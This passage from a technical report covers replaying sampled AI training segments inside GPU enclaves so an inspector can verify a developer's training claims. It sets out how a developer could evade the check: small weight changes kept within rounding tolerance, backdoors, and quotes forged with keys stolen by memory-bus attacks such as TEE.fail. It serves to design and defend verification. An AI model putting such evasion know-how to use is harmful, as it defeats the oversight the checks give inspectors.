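| 27% | 4.9 hours | 1.27% |
| 48% | 5.7 hours | 1.48% |
| 3.03 times | 11.7 hours | 3.03% |

Loading the checkpoint and checking attestation add seconds or minutes. The number of segments replayed affects the total time much more. A 90 percent chance of catching a developer who falsified one segment in ten requires 22 replays. These would take 85 hours in ordinary mode and 97 hours in confidential mode, a slowdown of only half a day.

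The number of GPUs can matter even more. A developer might have used 1,024 GPUs to reach 13.95 seconds per step, while the replay server has eight. If the speed falls in proportion, each step takes about 30 minutes and the segment takes three weeks. A 13 percent slowdown then adds almost three days. Shortening the segment to 100 steps would save far more time than any tuning, but this is possible only if the developer saved checkpoints that close together.

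For most sampled replays, the slowdown should not determine whether the parties use confidential mode. It matters when they have a deadline, need the server for many inspections or can replay only on a few GPUs. It also matters for very short jobs, such as replaying one block of layers for a few steps. Yang and colleagues found that a kernel's first launches take much longer than later ones and that reserving GPU memory takes more than five times as long in confidential mode. A job with only seconds of training may therefore spend most of its time starting up.

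The slowdown would matter most if the parties agreed to run all the training inside enclaves instead of replaying a sample. A 13 percent slowdown would add about two days to the 16-day run, and the developer would need protected hardware for the whole run.

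## Replaying a segment that needs several servers

Large training runs use hundreds or thousands of servers, but a replay can often run on one. If a server can hold the model, it can process the whole batch in parts and add up the gradients. A replay needs several servers when the model exceeds one server's protected memory or when one server would take too long. Confidential mode makes it difficult to use several servers because it blocks the direct route between the GPUs and the network.

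### How training divides the work

Developers usually combine several of the four methods below. The last column gives estimates for a model with 70 billion parameters and 80 layers that passes 8,192 numbers per token between layers. The batch has four million tokens, and the work is divided between two servers with eight B200s each.

| Method | How it divides the work | What travels between servers | Sent per GPU and step |
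|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | Each worker (a group of GPUs with its own copy of the model) processes part of the batch | Gradients, once per step | 17.5 GB |
| Pipeline parallelism | Each server holds a group of neighbouring layers | Activations going forward and gradients coming back | 8 GB |
| Tensor parallelism | Each GPU holds part of every large matrix | Partial results, about four times per layer | 2,600 GB |
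| Expert parallelism | Each GPU holds some of a mixture-of-experts model's sub-networks | Tokens and results, at every layer with experts | Depends on the routing |

Asad and Grunseid measured about 550 trillion operations per second on each protected B200 in their bf16 training test. At that speed, 16 GPUs would take about 190 seconds to do the arithmetic for one step of the example. Sending 2,600 GB at 10 GB/s, the speed of the encrypted path between GPU and CPU, would take another 260 seconds. Tensor parallelism should therefore stay inside a server, where developers normally keep it because NVLink is much faster than a network.

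Asad and Grunseid recommend expert parallelism over tensor parallelism for running models on one protected server, because it reduces the encrypted traffic between GPUs. This advice does not apply when the experts are on different servers, because many tokens would then cross the network at every layer that has experts.

### The route from one server to another

Asad and Grunseid report that confidential mode blocks GPUDirect RDMA outright, which the network cards need to move gradients straight from one server's GPU memory to the other's. A question on Nvidia's developer forum, *GPUDirect RDMA in CC mode*, cites the same restriction in the company's release notes. The gradients therefore have to pass through both CPUs.

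1. The GPU encrypts the gradients and puts them in the driver's bounce buffer.
2. The driver decrypts them into the virtual machine's private memory.
3. The virtual machine encrypts them again, using a key that it shares with the virtual machine on the other server, and puts them in memory that the network card can read.
4. The network card sends them to the other server.
5. The second virtual machine decrypts them into its own private memory.
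6. Its driver encrypts them for the GPU, which fetches and decrypts them.

The encryption in step 3 protects the gradients from the hosts, the network cards and anyone who taps the cables. Nvidia's communication library, NCCL, does not encrypt them, so the parties have to do it themselves, for example with an encrypted tunnel between the virtual machines.

Nobody appears to have published a benchmark of training on several protected servers, so for now the parties have to rely on estimates. Asad and Grunseid left transfers between servers out of their measurements, and Verma and Drean tested one server at a time. Lee and colleagues used at most four GPUs in their emulation.

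### An estimate for two servers

Suppose each server holds a full copy of the 70-billion-parameter model and processes half the batch. The gradients take up 140 GB in bf16. The eight GPUs in each server first add up their gradients over NVLink, so that each GPU ends up with the server's total for an eighth of the weights. Each GPU then exchanges its eighth with its counterpart on the other server. With S servers and G bytes of gradients, each GPU sends

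V = (G/8) · 2(S − 1)/S

For two servers, V is 17.5 GB. Sending this takes 1.75 seconds at 10 GB/s and 0.35 seconds at 50 GB/s, the speed of a 400-gigabit network card with direct access to the GPU.

The exchange takes 1.75 seconds if all the stages of the route run at once, but would take about 6 seconds if they ran one after another: 1.75 seconds at each end to move data between GPU and CPU, and 1.3 seconds at each end to encrypt or decrypt the network traffic. I calculated the 1.3 seconds for one CPU core per GPU, working at 13.9 GB/s, which Asad and Grunseid give as a core's limit. If the original run added up its gradients in 32 bits, all these times double.

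Gradient accumulation reduces the effect of the gradient exchange on the total time. Each server processes its half of the batch in several smaller passes, and the servers need to exchange gradients only after the last one. If an exchange takes X seconds and each of k passes takes p seconds, the exchange lengthens the work by a fraction X/(kp).

In the example, a pass of 62,500 tokens takes about 6 seconds, and each server makes 32 passes per step.

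| Passes before each exchange | Computing time | Added by a 1.75-second exchange | Added by a 6-second exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 s | 29% | 100% |
| 4 | 24 s | 7% | 25% |
| 32 | 191 s | 0.9% | 3% |

Some training programs exchange gradients after every pass unless the developer changes a setting. Changing the setting only for the replay alters the order in which gradients are added, so it is better to change it before the original run.

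Accumulation reduces only the gradient traffic. If the two servers also divide the weights between them, as *ZeRO* allows, they have to collect the missing weights twice in every pass. Each GPU then sends another 17.5 GB per pass, however many passes are accumulated. If the weights fit within one server, a replay should divide them only among that server's GPUs.

Losing GPUDirect RDMA would be far more serious for a full training run inside enclaves than for a replay. With 128 servers, each server would compute for only about 3 seconds per step, but each GPU would have to send almost 35 GB, which would take 3.5 seconds even if all the stages overlapped perfectly. A replay on a few servers avoids this because each server computes for much longer between exchanges.

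### TDISP and TEE-I/O

TEE-I/O refers to hardware that lets devices exchange data directly with a TEE. A virtual machine uses a protocol called TDISP to accept a device. The CPU and the device first encrypt the PCIe link between them in hardware, using a standard called IDE. The device then locks its configuration so that the host cannot change it, and the virtual machine checks the device's identity and settings before accepting it. The device can then read and write the virtual machine's private memory without a bounce buffer.

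Asad and Grunseid expect that GPUDirect RDMA could work inside the protected boundary if both the GPU and the network card supported TDISP. The card would then handle plaintext, so the parties would have to attest its firmware, and the card would have to encrypt the data before sending it to the other server.

CPUs, GPUs, network cards and Linux all have to support TDISP, and in late 2026 they do not yet appear to work together. Intel's CPU support is called TDX Connect, and AMD's is called SEV-TIO. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe TDISP as a future option for the B100 and B200, and say any PCIe switch between the CPU and GPU must also support the encrypted link. In June 2026, Asad and Grunseid wrote that the necessary hardware and driver support had not shipped for their B200 server. It is unclear which network cards, if any, support the whole protocol.

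Linux is adding support in stages. Version 6.19 added link encryption and the first groundwork for SEV-TIO, according to *Linux 6.19 Introduces PCIe Link Encryption & Device Authentication, AMD SEV-TIO Enabling*, a Phoronix report reposted by LinuxBot. *PCI/TSM* (Kardashevskiy, 2026), submitted in February 2026, contains AMD code for the next stage, in which the device locks its configuration and the virtual machine accepts it. Later stages add direct access to private memory and full attestation of the device.

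Intel's part was less advanced. Xu (2026), in *PCI/TSM*, submitted code for TDX Connect in March that covers only link encryption, and reviewers were still discussing it in the thread *coco/tdx-host* in July. When Linux 7.2 was in testing, the main file for TDISP had not changed since Williams (2025), in *PCI/TSM*, edited it the previous November. Later versions may have added the missing support, but the parties should not plan a replay around TDISP until someone has shown it working with their exact CPU, GPU and network card.

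### How far a 72-GPU rack goes

A protected rack would postpone the problem to larger models by joining more GPUs over NVLink. The Vera Rubin NVL72 has 20.7 TB of GPU memory, according to NVIDIA's datasheet. At 16 bytes per parameter, that is enough for about 1.3 trillion parameters before activations, nine times as many as eight B300s can hold. A one-trillion-parameter model would leave about 65 GB per GPU for activations.

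According to NVIDIA's product page, traffic that leaves the rack goes over InfiniBand or Ethernet. The same obstacle therefore returns for models too large for one rack. NVIDIA also advertises "Confidential Bare Metal" to companies that build the largest models, but it is unclear whether this restores GPUDirect RDMA. The rack is also a poor match for models trained on Hopper or Blackwell GPUs, which may round differently from the rack's GPUs.

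### Linking several enclaves

The most direct solution is to connect several protected servers and replay the segment much as it originally ran. Pipeline parallelism suits models too large for one server because no server has to hold the whole model. In the example, it also sends about half as much data per GPU as data parallelism.

Every server has to verify that the others are genuine, or the host could add a fake server to the group and receive the weights. A signed list of the genuine servers is simpler than having them all check each other's attestation, which would take 120 pairwise checks for 16 servers.

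1. The developer and the inspector attest each server as they would a single one, with its virtual machine's public key in the evidence.
2. Both parties sign a list of the public keys, with each server's position in the group and a number that identifies this replay.
3. Each virtual machine verifies the two signatures and connects only to servers whose keys are on the list.
4. The developer releases the file keys to the listed servers.

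The agreed image has to contain the parties' public keys so the virtual machines can check the signatures. If a server restarts, it loses its private key, and the parties have to attest it again and sign a new list. The servers should also number their encrypted messages, as the driver and the GPU do, so a host cannot resend an earlier step's gradients.

This method can check every calculation in the segment, but only if none of the servers is compromised. In data parallelism, each server holds a full copy of the weights, so compromising one server exposes them. A compromised server can also falsify the verdict by sending whatever gradient makes the total match the recorded result. Using more servers gives an attacker more machines to try to compromise. The hosts can see how much data the servers exchange and when.

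### Replaying one worker's share

The inspector can instead check the contribution of a single data-parallel worker. If a run has N workers, the gradient for step t is the average of their separate gradients:

gₜ = (gₜ,₁ + gₜ,₂ + … + gₜ,ₙ)/N

where the last term belongs to worker N. No published system appears to have tested this method for confidential replay, but it could work as follows.

1. During the segment, the developer saves the weights, the optimizer state, each worker's gradient and the average at every step. It divides the files into slices and gives the inspector a hash of each slice.
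2. The inspector picks a step and a worker.
3. An enclave loads the weights and that worker's part of the batch, recomputes the gradient and compares it with the recorded one.
4. The enclave takes a random selection of slices, averages the recorded gradients of all the workers for those slices, and compares the results with the recorded average.
5. It applies the optimizer to the same slices and compares the results with the weights recorded for the next step.

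The last two checks need little memory because averaging and Adam both treat each weight separately. If the run used gradient clipping, which shrinks the whole gradient when it is too large, the enclave also has to compute the size of the full average gradient, but it can do this one slice at a time.

Recomputing a worker's gradient requires the weights and gradients but not the optimizer state, so it takes 4 bytes of memory per parameter instead of 16. Not counting memory for activations, eight B200s could therefore check one worker's share of the work for a model with up to 366 billion parameters, compared with 91 billion for a full replay. The limit falls to 244 billion if the gradients use 32 bits. For a larger model, even one worker's share needs several servers or has to be split into blocks.

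Storage is the main practical difficulty. With 128 workers, the gradients of the 70-billion-parameter model take up about 18 TB per step, and ordinary training software does not keep them. When GPUs add gradients around a ring, they pass on only running sums, so the developer would have to save each worker's gradients before this exchange. As with blocks, the developer could record them on demand, for a segment of just a few steps.

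Checking one worker's gradient does not verify those of the other 127. A developer could put the whole falsification into one worker's gradient and compute the others correctly. If that worker's gradient is false at every step, the inspector needs 294 random single-worker checks for a 90 percent chance of finding it. Checking all 128 workers at one step would find it with certainty, but requires recomputing the whole gradient for that step.

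Because the run averages 128 gradients, a single worker has to change its own gradient by 128 times the desired change in the average. So the enclave can also compare the sizes of all the recorded gradients and flag unusually large ones. But honest gradients vary from worker to worker, so a small falsification could still pass.

Mixture-of-experts models can be harder to replay. Some limit how many tokens each expert accepts, so tokens from one worker can displace those from another. The enclave would then need a record of which tokens each expert accepted, and it could not fully verify that record from one worker's tokens alone.

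### Choosing among the methods

Replaying separate blocks of layers, as AFTune does, avoids the network altogether. But if the original run used gradient clipping, each block needs the size of the gradient across the whole model. The enclave has to take this number from the record and can confirm it only by replaying the other blocks for the same step.

| Method | Main cost | What remains unchecked within the segment |
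|---|---|---|
| Whole model on one server, batch in parts | Time | Nothing |
| Several linked enclaves | Encrypted network traffic and attestation of every server | Nothing, if every server is sound |
| One worker's share | Storing every worker's gradients | Other workers' gradients, other steps and the slices not selected |
| One block at a time | Storing activations and gradients at the edges | The other blocks, including their contribution to gradient clipping |

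If a model fits on one server, accepting a longer replay is usually best. In the 70-billion-parameter example, eight B200s would take about 6.4 minutes per step, or 11 hours for 100 steps. A second server would cut that time by about half, but the parties would have to build a protected network and trust another machine.

If a model doesn't fit on one server, replaying it in blocks is the more cautious choice, as long as the developer can record the data at the block edges. Linking enclaves makes more sense when the parties want to check a whole segment and can guard all the servers in one room. Replaying one worker's share is most useful as a quick additional check on models of up to a few hundred billion parameters, because it tests the data and the full forward and backward passes without loading the optimizer state for the whole model.

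## Comparing the results and signing the verdict

After replaying the last step of the segment, the program in the enclave compares the weights it computed with the checkpoint the developer committed to. The two may differ slightly even if the declaration is true, because GPUs round after every addition and the replay may add the same numbers in a different order.

### One sum with two answers

The 16-bit format bf16 keeps eight significant binary digits. Between 256 and 512 it has room only for even numbers, and 257, which lies halfway between two of them, rounds to 256. Adding 256, 1 and 1 from left to right therefore gives

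(256 + 1) + 1 = 256 + 1 = 256

but adding the two small numbers first gives

256 + (1 + 1) = 256 + 2 = 258

GPUs usually add in 32 bits, where the rounding is about 65,000 times finer than in bfloat16. But a training step contains trillions of additions, and each step starts from weights that already carry the previous step's rounding errors.

Some kernels add numbers in an order that varies between runs. Attention kernels often do this in the backward pass by using atomic additions, where many threads add to the same number in whatever order they finish. *DASH* (2026) repeated identical backward passes and found that the gradients differed by about 10⁻⁴ with ordinary kernels and not at all with deterministic kernels, which fix the order.

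The number of GPUs also affects whether results match. In *CertiSum*, Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on two GPUs and got identical results when they repeated the run. With four GPUs, the results changed. This altered 18 times as many of the model's output tokens in MXFP4, a 4-bit format, as in bf16.

*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) adds two further causes. A GPU can compute a × b + c with one rounding or two, and the compiler chooses which. Random numbers can also depend on how a GPU divides its work, even with the same seed, and two runs that draw different numbers diverge at once.

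### How confidential mode can cause a mismatch

A GPU in confidential mode computes on plaintext with its usual cores, so the same kernel adding in the same order should give the same bits. But confidential mode can change which kernel runs and how the GPUs combine their gradients.

Without multicast, the switches can no longer add up the gradients, so the GPUs must. Verma and Drean report that Blackwell GPUs either pass running sums around a ring or use a tree, adding in pairs and then adding those sums together. The developer should therefore record which method NCCL used in the original run, and the parties should check which one it uses in the enclave.

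Automatic tuners may also choose different kernels from those in the original run, because confidential mode disables the event timer they rely on. Asad and Grunseid replaced the timer with a clock on the GPU. This gives the tuners valid times, but their choices may still differ when two kernels are almost equally fast.

Nobody appears to have measured how much these changes alter the weights. Neither Asad and Grunseid nor Verma and Drean compared the numerical results of training with and without confidential mode, so the effect on a replay's accuracy is an inference. The parties can test it in the trial they use to estimate the slowdown, by running a hundred steps on dummy text with confidential mode off and then on, and comparing hashes of the final weights.

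### Fixing the order before training

The best remedy is to settle the kernels and the order of addition before the original run and include them in the declaration. vLLM's *Reproducibility*, a software guide, gives working settings for Megatron. They turn on its deterministic mode, forbid nondeterministic algorithms, fix the workspace of Nvidia's matrix library and make NCCL use a ring. With a ring, the GPUs do the addition whether confidential computing is on or off, so it should no longer matter that the switches can't do it.

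A random seed alone is not enough to make a replay match bit for bit. AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility*, a guide to the company's training software, treats seeded runs and bitwise determinism as separate goals. The declaration should also list the GPU model, the driver and library versions, the kernel chosen for each operation, the number of GPUs and how they divided the work. It should record how the program grouped the gradients, because regrouping them can change the order in which the GPUs add them.

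The developer could instead train in confidential mode from the start, so that the software makes its automatic choices under the same conditions in training and replay. But this slows the whole training run, and the tuners could still make different choices in the replay. Recording the choices slows training less and is more reliable.

A replay on fewer GPUs than the original run must also combine the gradients in the same order as the original. Donaghy and colleagues trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 48 H100s and published a hash for every training step. Their audit program can replay any step on one device. It processes the 48 GPUs' shares of the batch one after another, adds up the gradients from each server's eight GPUs in a fixed order, and combines the six servers' totals in the same pairs as the cluster did. An eight-GPU enclave could use this method to reproduce a step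 from a much larger cluster exactly, if the original run also used a fixed order.

| Method | Where results stay identical | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Megatron's deterministic mode | Repeated runs on the same setup | 2% |
| CertiSum | Different numbers of GPUs, and AMD and Nvidia GPUs | 12–61% longer steps at larger input sizes |
| OPEN-1B | CPUs, Nvidia GPUs and Apple GPUs | 5.2–6.8 times slower than ordinary PyTorch |

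The 2 percent figure comes from Rhyner and colleagues' comparison of earlier work. A developer that expects a replay on the same type of server could easily accept that overhead, and might want determinism anyway. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports using deterministic kernels throughout the training of a frontier model, with minimal overhead, and describes them as useful for debugging. Those kernels also give each token the same result wherever the token sits in the batch, which would help a replay that splits the batch differently. This property can add more overhead in other implementations. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) cites a loss of about 20 percent in matrix-multiplication throughput for such kernels.

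Matching results across GPU types is harder because the chips may round intermediate results differently, even with a fixed order of operations. CertiSum avoids this rounding by using MXFP4, whose numbers have so few digits that a 32-bit sum of their products is usually exact, and exact sums are the same in any order. The program checks whether each sum is certain to be exact and, if not, recomputes it with a slower method. In 200-step tests, training gave identical results on AMD and Nvidia GPUs. The method works only for runs in MXFP4, so it can't help with an existing bf16 model trained on Hopper. OPEN-1B's method covers more hardware, but it requires slow kernels in the original run as well as the replay, which few developers of large models would accept.

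### Exact match or tolerance

If the replay should match the original training run bit for bit, the program hashes the replay's final weights and compares the hash with the commitment. Requiring an exact match leaves no tolerance for rounding error that a cheating developer could exploit. But a single wrong bit gives an unrelated hash, so a mismatch does not show how large the difference was.

Otherwise, the program needs a tolerance. It loads the recorded weights W, checks them against their commitment, and compares them with the replayed weights W′. AFTune, the system by Jin and colleagues that replays a model in blocks of layers, uses the relative error

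e = ‖W′ − W‖ / ‖W‖

where ‖W‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The block passes if e is no greater than the tolerance τ.

This measure can be too generous for a short segment. Suppose honest training would move the weights by 0.1 percent of their size. With a tolerance of 0.1 percent, a developer that had skipped the segment and recorded the old weights again would pass. Jin and colleagues argue that hash checks alone catch skipped training, but a developer can compute valid hashes of invented arrays. The comparison of values has to catch this, so a safer measure is

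e = ‖W′ − W‖ / ‖W − W₀‖

where W₀ is the checkpoint at the start of the segment. Skipped training now makes the denominator zero, which the program should treat as a failure. If the developer recorded only half the movement, in the right direction, the error is 100 percent.

The parties should set the tolerance before the inspector picks any segments. They can run the declared code on dummy data, once on the developer's ordinary GPUs and once in the enclave, and set the tolerance slightly above the largest difference between the two runs. The inspector should also insist on deterministic kernels wherever they exist, because a developer that wanted a wide tolerance could choose noisy ones.

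### How large AFTune's errors were

Jin and colleagues trained on GPUs and replayed on a CPU, which is a harder test than replaying on the same type of GPU. The errors in the weights grew with the number of layers and the number of steps in a block, because longer calculations accumulate more rounding error. Shorter segments therefore allow a narrower tolerance.

They then looked for the smallest changes that would let an attacker control the model's behaviour. For training, they altered the weights to plant a backdoor or force a wrong answer. For inference, they altered the activations at the edges of the blocks to change the model's output.

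| What the check compares | Number format | Replay error | Smallest successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights after training | bf16 | Small for every block size | Orders of magnitude larger than the error |
| Activations during inference | bf16 | Too large for a reliable check | Often within or near the error |
| Activations during inference | 32-bit | 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller than in bf16 | Orders of magnitude larger than the error |
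| Activations during inference | 64-bit | Negligible | Far larger than the error |

An attacker can therefore change the output of a bf16 model by amounts that look like rounding. Jin and colleagues consider this difficult in practice, because finding the right changes takes longer than the few seconds a provider has to answer a customer. A developer preparing records for a later inspection has no such deadline, so the attack could matter for replays in blocks, which also compare activations at the block edges. Running the model in 32 bits would prevent it but slow the original training considerably, so deterministic kernels and exact matching are more practical.

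The result for training is reassuring but narrow, because Jin and colleagues tested only a single change to the weights. A developer could instead make a small change in every segment. If each segment may differ by 0.01 percent, 100 changes in the same direction could move the weights by up to 1 percent. Each segment would pass because its replay starts from the recorded checkpoint, which already contains the earlier changes. Donaghy and colleagues also point out that a few examples can be enough to install a backdoor. The effect of those examples on a large batch might be smaller than the tolerance.

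### How PAL*M binds a result to its inputs

A verdict is useful only if the inspector knows which files the program used. Chantasantitam and colleagues designed PAL*M to prove this for training, fine-tuning and other operations without revealing the model or data.

The training data cause the most difficulty. A large dataset does not fit in the enclave's memory, so it stays on a disk that the host controls. If the program hashed the whole dataset first and read it later, the host could swap records in between. The program therefore hashes each record at the moment it reads it. It attaches the record's index i to the record dᵢ and multiplies the hashes together:

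H = h(d₁ ∥ 1) · h(d₂ ∥ 2) · … · h(dₙ ∥ n) mod q

Here h is a hash function and q is a 2,048-bit prime. Multiplication modulo q gives the same result in any order, so H stays the same however the program shuffles the data. If the host returns record 9 when the program asks for record 5, H changes. The method requires the program to read every record exactly once. For partial reads, Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest a Merkle tree, a tree of hashes that can confirm one record without the others.

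A replay of one segment reads only part of the dataset, but in a declared order. It could therefore use an ordinary running hash, which would be faster and would also confirm the order.

The whole procedure works as follows.

1. Someone requests an operation, such as training, and sends a challenge and the inputs.
2. The host stores the inputs on disk, and the confidential virtual machine hashes them as it reads them.
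3. The virtual machine runs the operation on the CPU and GPU and hashes the outputs.
4. It obtains the GPU's attestation report and adds it to the measurements.
5. It requests a CPU quote that binds the operation, the challenge, and the hashes of the inputs and outputs.
6. The checker verifies the quote and compares the hashes with the values it expects.

For training, the inputs are the model's architecture, the data, the settings and the tokenizer, and the output is the trained model. A quote from this procedure would show that the measured program turned these inputs into this model, but it would not verify an earlier training run. To do that, the replay program has to compare its results with the earlier run's and include the verdict in its outputs.

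On their TDX server with one H100, Chantasantitam and colleagues trained GPT-2 on a collection of books for nearly seven hours.

| Where the data were | Without the hashing | With it | Added time, as a share of the time with hashing |
|---|---|---|---|
| In protected memory | 401.60 min | 401.65 min | 0.014% |
| On disk | 401.20 min | 425.03 min | 5.61% |

Both baselines already ran in a confidential virtual machine, so these figures exclude the slowdown from confidential computing itself. Hashing took about 2.4 milliseconds per record regardless of the model's size, so it takes a smaller share of the training time when the model needs more computation per record. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B took only 1.4 percent longer with the data on disk. Chantasantitam and colleagues left training on several servers to future work.

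They also checked the protocol with Tamarin, a program that searches every possible sequence of messages for an attack. The attacker in their model controls the host and the network but cannot break hashes or signatures. Tamarin proved that this attacker cannot forge or reuse a quote, or change the inputs, without detection. The proof assumes that the CPU, the GPU and the link between them are sound. It does not cover mistakes in the training code, side channels (which reveal secrets through timing or power use), or physical attacks such as tapping the memory or swapping the GPU.

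### What leaves the enclave

The enclave should release one short record for each replay.

| Item | Why the inspector needs it |
|---|---|
| "Pass" or "fail" | It is the result |
| Segment and attempt number | The developer cannot present a pass from another segment |
| Commitments to the two checkpoints, the data, the code and the settings | They show which files the program used |
| Tolerance and error measure, or "exact" | A pass with a very wide tolerance means little |
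| Software measurement | It identifies the program that made the comparison |

The CPU's quote already contains the software measurement. The program hashes the other items into the quote's free field:

V = SHA512(c ∥ p ∥ r)

where r is the record, c is a new challenge from the inspector, and p is the public key from the attestation at the start. The key links the verdict to the enclave that the parties checked.

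Using a new challenge for each attempt also prevents the developer from repeating a replay until it passes and showing only the last result. The inspector counts the challenges sent and the verdicts received, and asks about any missing verdicts.

AFTune releases only "pass" or "fail", which protects the developer's secrets best but makes a failure hard to investigate. The parties could agree to also release the error's rough size, for example as one of eight ranges. This would add three bits per replay, which is negligible next to a model of many gigabytes. The program should never release the training code's error messages or the exact differences, because the differences could reveal something about the weights.

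### When an honest segment fails

A failed match does not prove cheating. The replay may have used a different kernel or a faulty GPU. The original run may also have been at fault. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao et al.) explains that bugs and hardware glitches can corrupt large training runs without being noticed until much later. The record then contains weights that the declared code would never produce, so every correct replay will fail to match it.

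The parties should agree on the next steps before the first replay:

1. Run the segment again in the same enclave with a new challenge. With deterministic settings, the two replays should match each other exactly.
2. Run it on a second attested machine of the same type, to rule out a faulty GPU.
3. Compare the kernels, library versions and NCCL method with the declaration. The developer may correct a mistake only from logs that it committed to before the inspection. Otherwise it could keep changing the settings until the segment passed.
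4. Find the first step at which the replay and the record differ, using hashes or checkpoints from within the segment.

| Pattern | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Two replays differ from each other | A nondeterministic kernel or faulty replay hardware |
| Small differences in many layers from the first step | Another kernel, software version or order of addition |
| An exact match up to one step, then a sudden difference | A glitch or restart in the original run, or tampering |
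| A large difference from the first step | Wrong data or random numbers, or a false declaration |

Locating the step requires records from the original run. Donaghy and colleagues hashed the weights at every step, which took about 6 seconds each time because the CPU did the hashing. On six servers, this reduced training speed by 22 percent. They expect hashing on the GPU to remove nearly all of the delay.

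A sudden difference at one step is the hardest case, because a developer could blame tampering on a glitch. The enclave can test whether the difference is small enough for a single bad step to explain. Adam limits how far one step can move a weight, usually to a few times the learning rate, even if the gradient is badly wrong, while thousands of undeclared steps can move the weights much further. However, a fault that corrupted the stored weights could also exceed this limit. Error logs from the glitch would support the developer's account if the developer had committed to them at the time.

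If the cause remains unclear, the inspector should mark the segment as unresolved and replay its neighbours. Some unresolved segments may be unavoidable. If honest segments fail 1 percent of the time, an inspection that replays 22 of them has about a 20 percent chance of at least one failure. The parties should agree in advance how many unresolved segments they will accept, and should not widen the tolerance after a failure.

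## Attacks that have broken the protections

A signed verdict can be trusted only if the CPU keeps its signing keys secret and its memory closed to the host. Since autumn 2025, researchers have broken both protections on Intel and AMD servers, in one case with less than $200 of equipment. No published attack appears to have directly broken the confidential mode of Nvidia's Hopper or Blackwell data-center GPUs. A replay is still vulnerable, because the confidential virtual machine holds the keys that encrypt all traffic to the GPU and the keys to the developer's files. Gu and colleagues point out that anyone who compromises the virtual machine also undermines the GPU's protection.

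### Two weaknesses in memory encryption

On current servers, the encryption of a confidential virtual machine's memory is deterministic, which *TEE Anchor* (2026) identifies as a major root cause of the recent physical attacks. The ciphertext depends on only three things:

C = E(K, a, P)

K is the key, a is the physical address and P is the plaintext. If a program writes the same value to the same address twice, the same ciphertext appears in memory twice. Someone who records the memory traffic can't decrypt it but can see when values repeat.

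Repeated ciphertext can reveal a short secret such as a signing key. Signing software often processes its key a few bits at a time, and the value it fetches from memory depends on those bits. An eavesdropper who has worked out which ciphertext stands for which value can reconstruct the key. Model weights are much harder to recover this way because they take so many different values, but an attacker who has the right key doesn't need to read them from memory.

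The other weakness is a lack of freshness, meaning that the CPU cannot check whether the contents of memory are current. If an attacker writes old ciphertext back to its original address, it decrypts correctly and the CPU accepts it. The encrypted connection to the GPU doesn't have this problem, because both ends count the messages.

TEEs detect replay (here meaning the return of old memory contents, not the rerunning of training) only in some attacks by software. SEV-SNP keeps a table of which virtual machine owns each page of memory. This table is meant to stop the host from writing old data back, but it has no effect on a device attached to the memory modules. Some papers suggest that TEEs detect every such replay. Asad and Grunseid, for example, list replay among the kinds of tampering that memory integrity covers.

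Intel's earlier TEE for personal computers, SGX, protected against both weaknesses, but only for a small amount of memory. According to *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), chipmakers dropped integrity and replay protection when they moved to servers, where the encrypted memory had to grow from 512 MB to 1 TB.

### TEE.fail

Chuang and colleagues, from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company van Schaik, disclosed TEE.fail on October 28, 2025. They built an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot, and used it to record traffic on DDR5, the type of memory in current servers. They spent less than $1,000 on second-hand parts, while earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. The attacker also needs control of the host's software, which a machine's owner always has. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state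 of permissionless TEEs* estimates that the attack takes about 15 minutes.

Chuang and colleagues mainly targeted the key at the base of Intel's attestation. The quoting enclave signs each quote, and another protected Intel program certifies the quoting enclave's signing key. They extracted the certifying program's key by recording a single signing operation. They could then certify signing keys they had made and sign quotes for any software, even software running without a TEE. The machine they took the key from had the status "UpToDate", Intel's highest, and a quote with nonsensical measurements passed Intel's checks at that status.

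They then got past Nvidia's attestation without breaking into a GPU. A GPU's report does not identify the virtual machine that uses the GPU, so they could present a valid report from another computer with a forged CPU quote. They demonstrated this on two applications, one for running programming notebooks and one for chatting with a language model. Both passed Nvidia's attestation while the work ran on an unprotected GPU.

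A developer could use the same method to sign a "pass" for a replay that never happened. An inspector could use it to make an unprotected machine look like the agreed enclave. The developer's key server would then release the file keys, and the inspector could decrypt the model.

The forger doesn't need access to the replay server. A stolen key can sign quotes on any computer, so a key from another Intel server would work unless the parties accept evidence only from the machine they recorded at installation. Chuang and colleagues recommend a similar restriction, a list of approved CPUs in secure locations. Such a list fails if someone extracted the key before the parties installed the machine, so they should know where the machine has been since it left the factory.

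Protecting only the attestation key would not be enough, because Chuang and colleagues also took a private key directly from an application inside an SGX enclave. On AMD's Zen 5 processors, they extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, while it ran in a confidential virtual machine. AMD's newest defence, ciphertext hiding, stops the host's software from reading encrypted memory but does not stop a device on the memory bus from doing so. In a replay, the obvious target would be the private key that matches p, the public key the developer's server uses to encrypt the file keys.

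### WireTap and Battering RAM

Two attacks on DDR4, the previous generation of server memory, came shortly before TEE.fail. WireTap, disclosed on September 30, 2025, also recorded memory traffic to extract an Intel attestation key. It cost about $1,000, according to Keysight (2025), and took under 45 minutes, according to the forum post. With that key, the attackers could forge quotes for SGX enclaves.

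Battering RAM, which cost under $50, uses an interposer to make two addresses lead to the same place in memory. An attacker can then put old or copied ciphertext where a protected program will read it. The researchers used this to read and change the contents of SGX enclaves.

Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) states that both attacks apply to third-generation Xeon processors. Intel introduced TDX with the fourth generation, which uses DDR5, so neither attack directly threatens a replay that uses TDX. Older AMD servers with DDR4 are a greater concern. According to AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, an attacker with access to the motherboard could compromise the secrecy and integrity of a protected virtual machine, and AMD plans no mitigation.

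### DDRop

DDR5 rules out the address trick behind Battering RAM, but *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) achieves a similar result by making chosen writes to memory disappear. The CPU then reads the old contents as if they were new. The attack uses an interposer built from $159 worth of parts. The attacker needs one brief visit to install it and does everything else through the host's software. The interposer runs at full speed, unlike TEE.fail's recording equipment, which slowed the memory down enough that it might give the attacker away.

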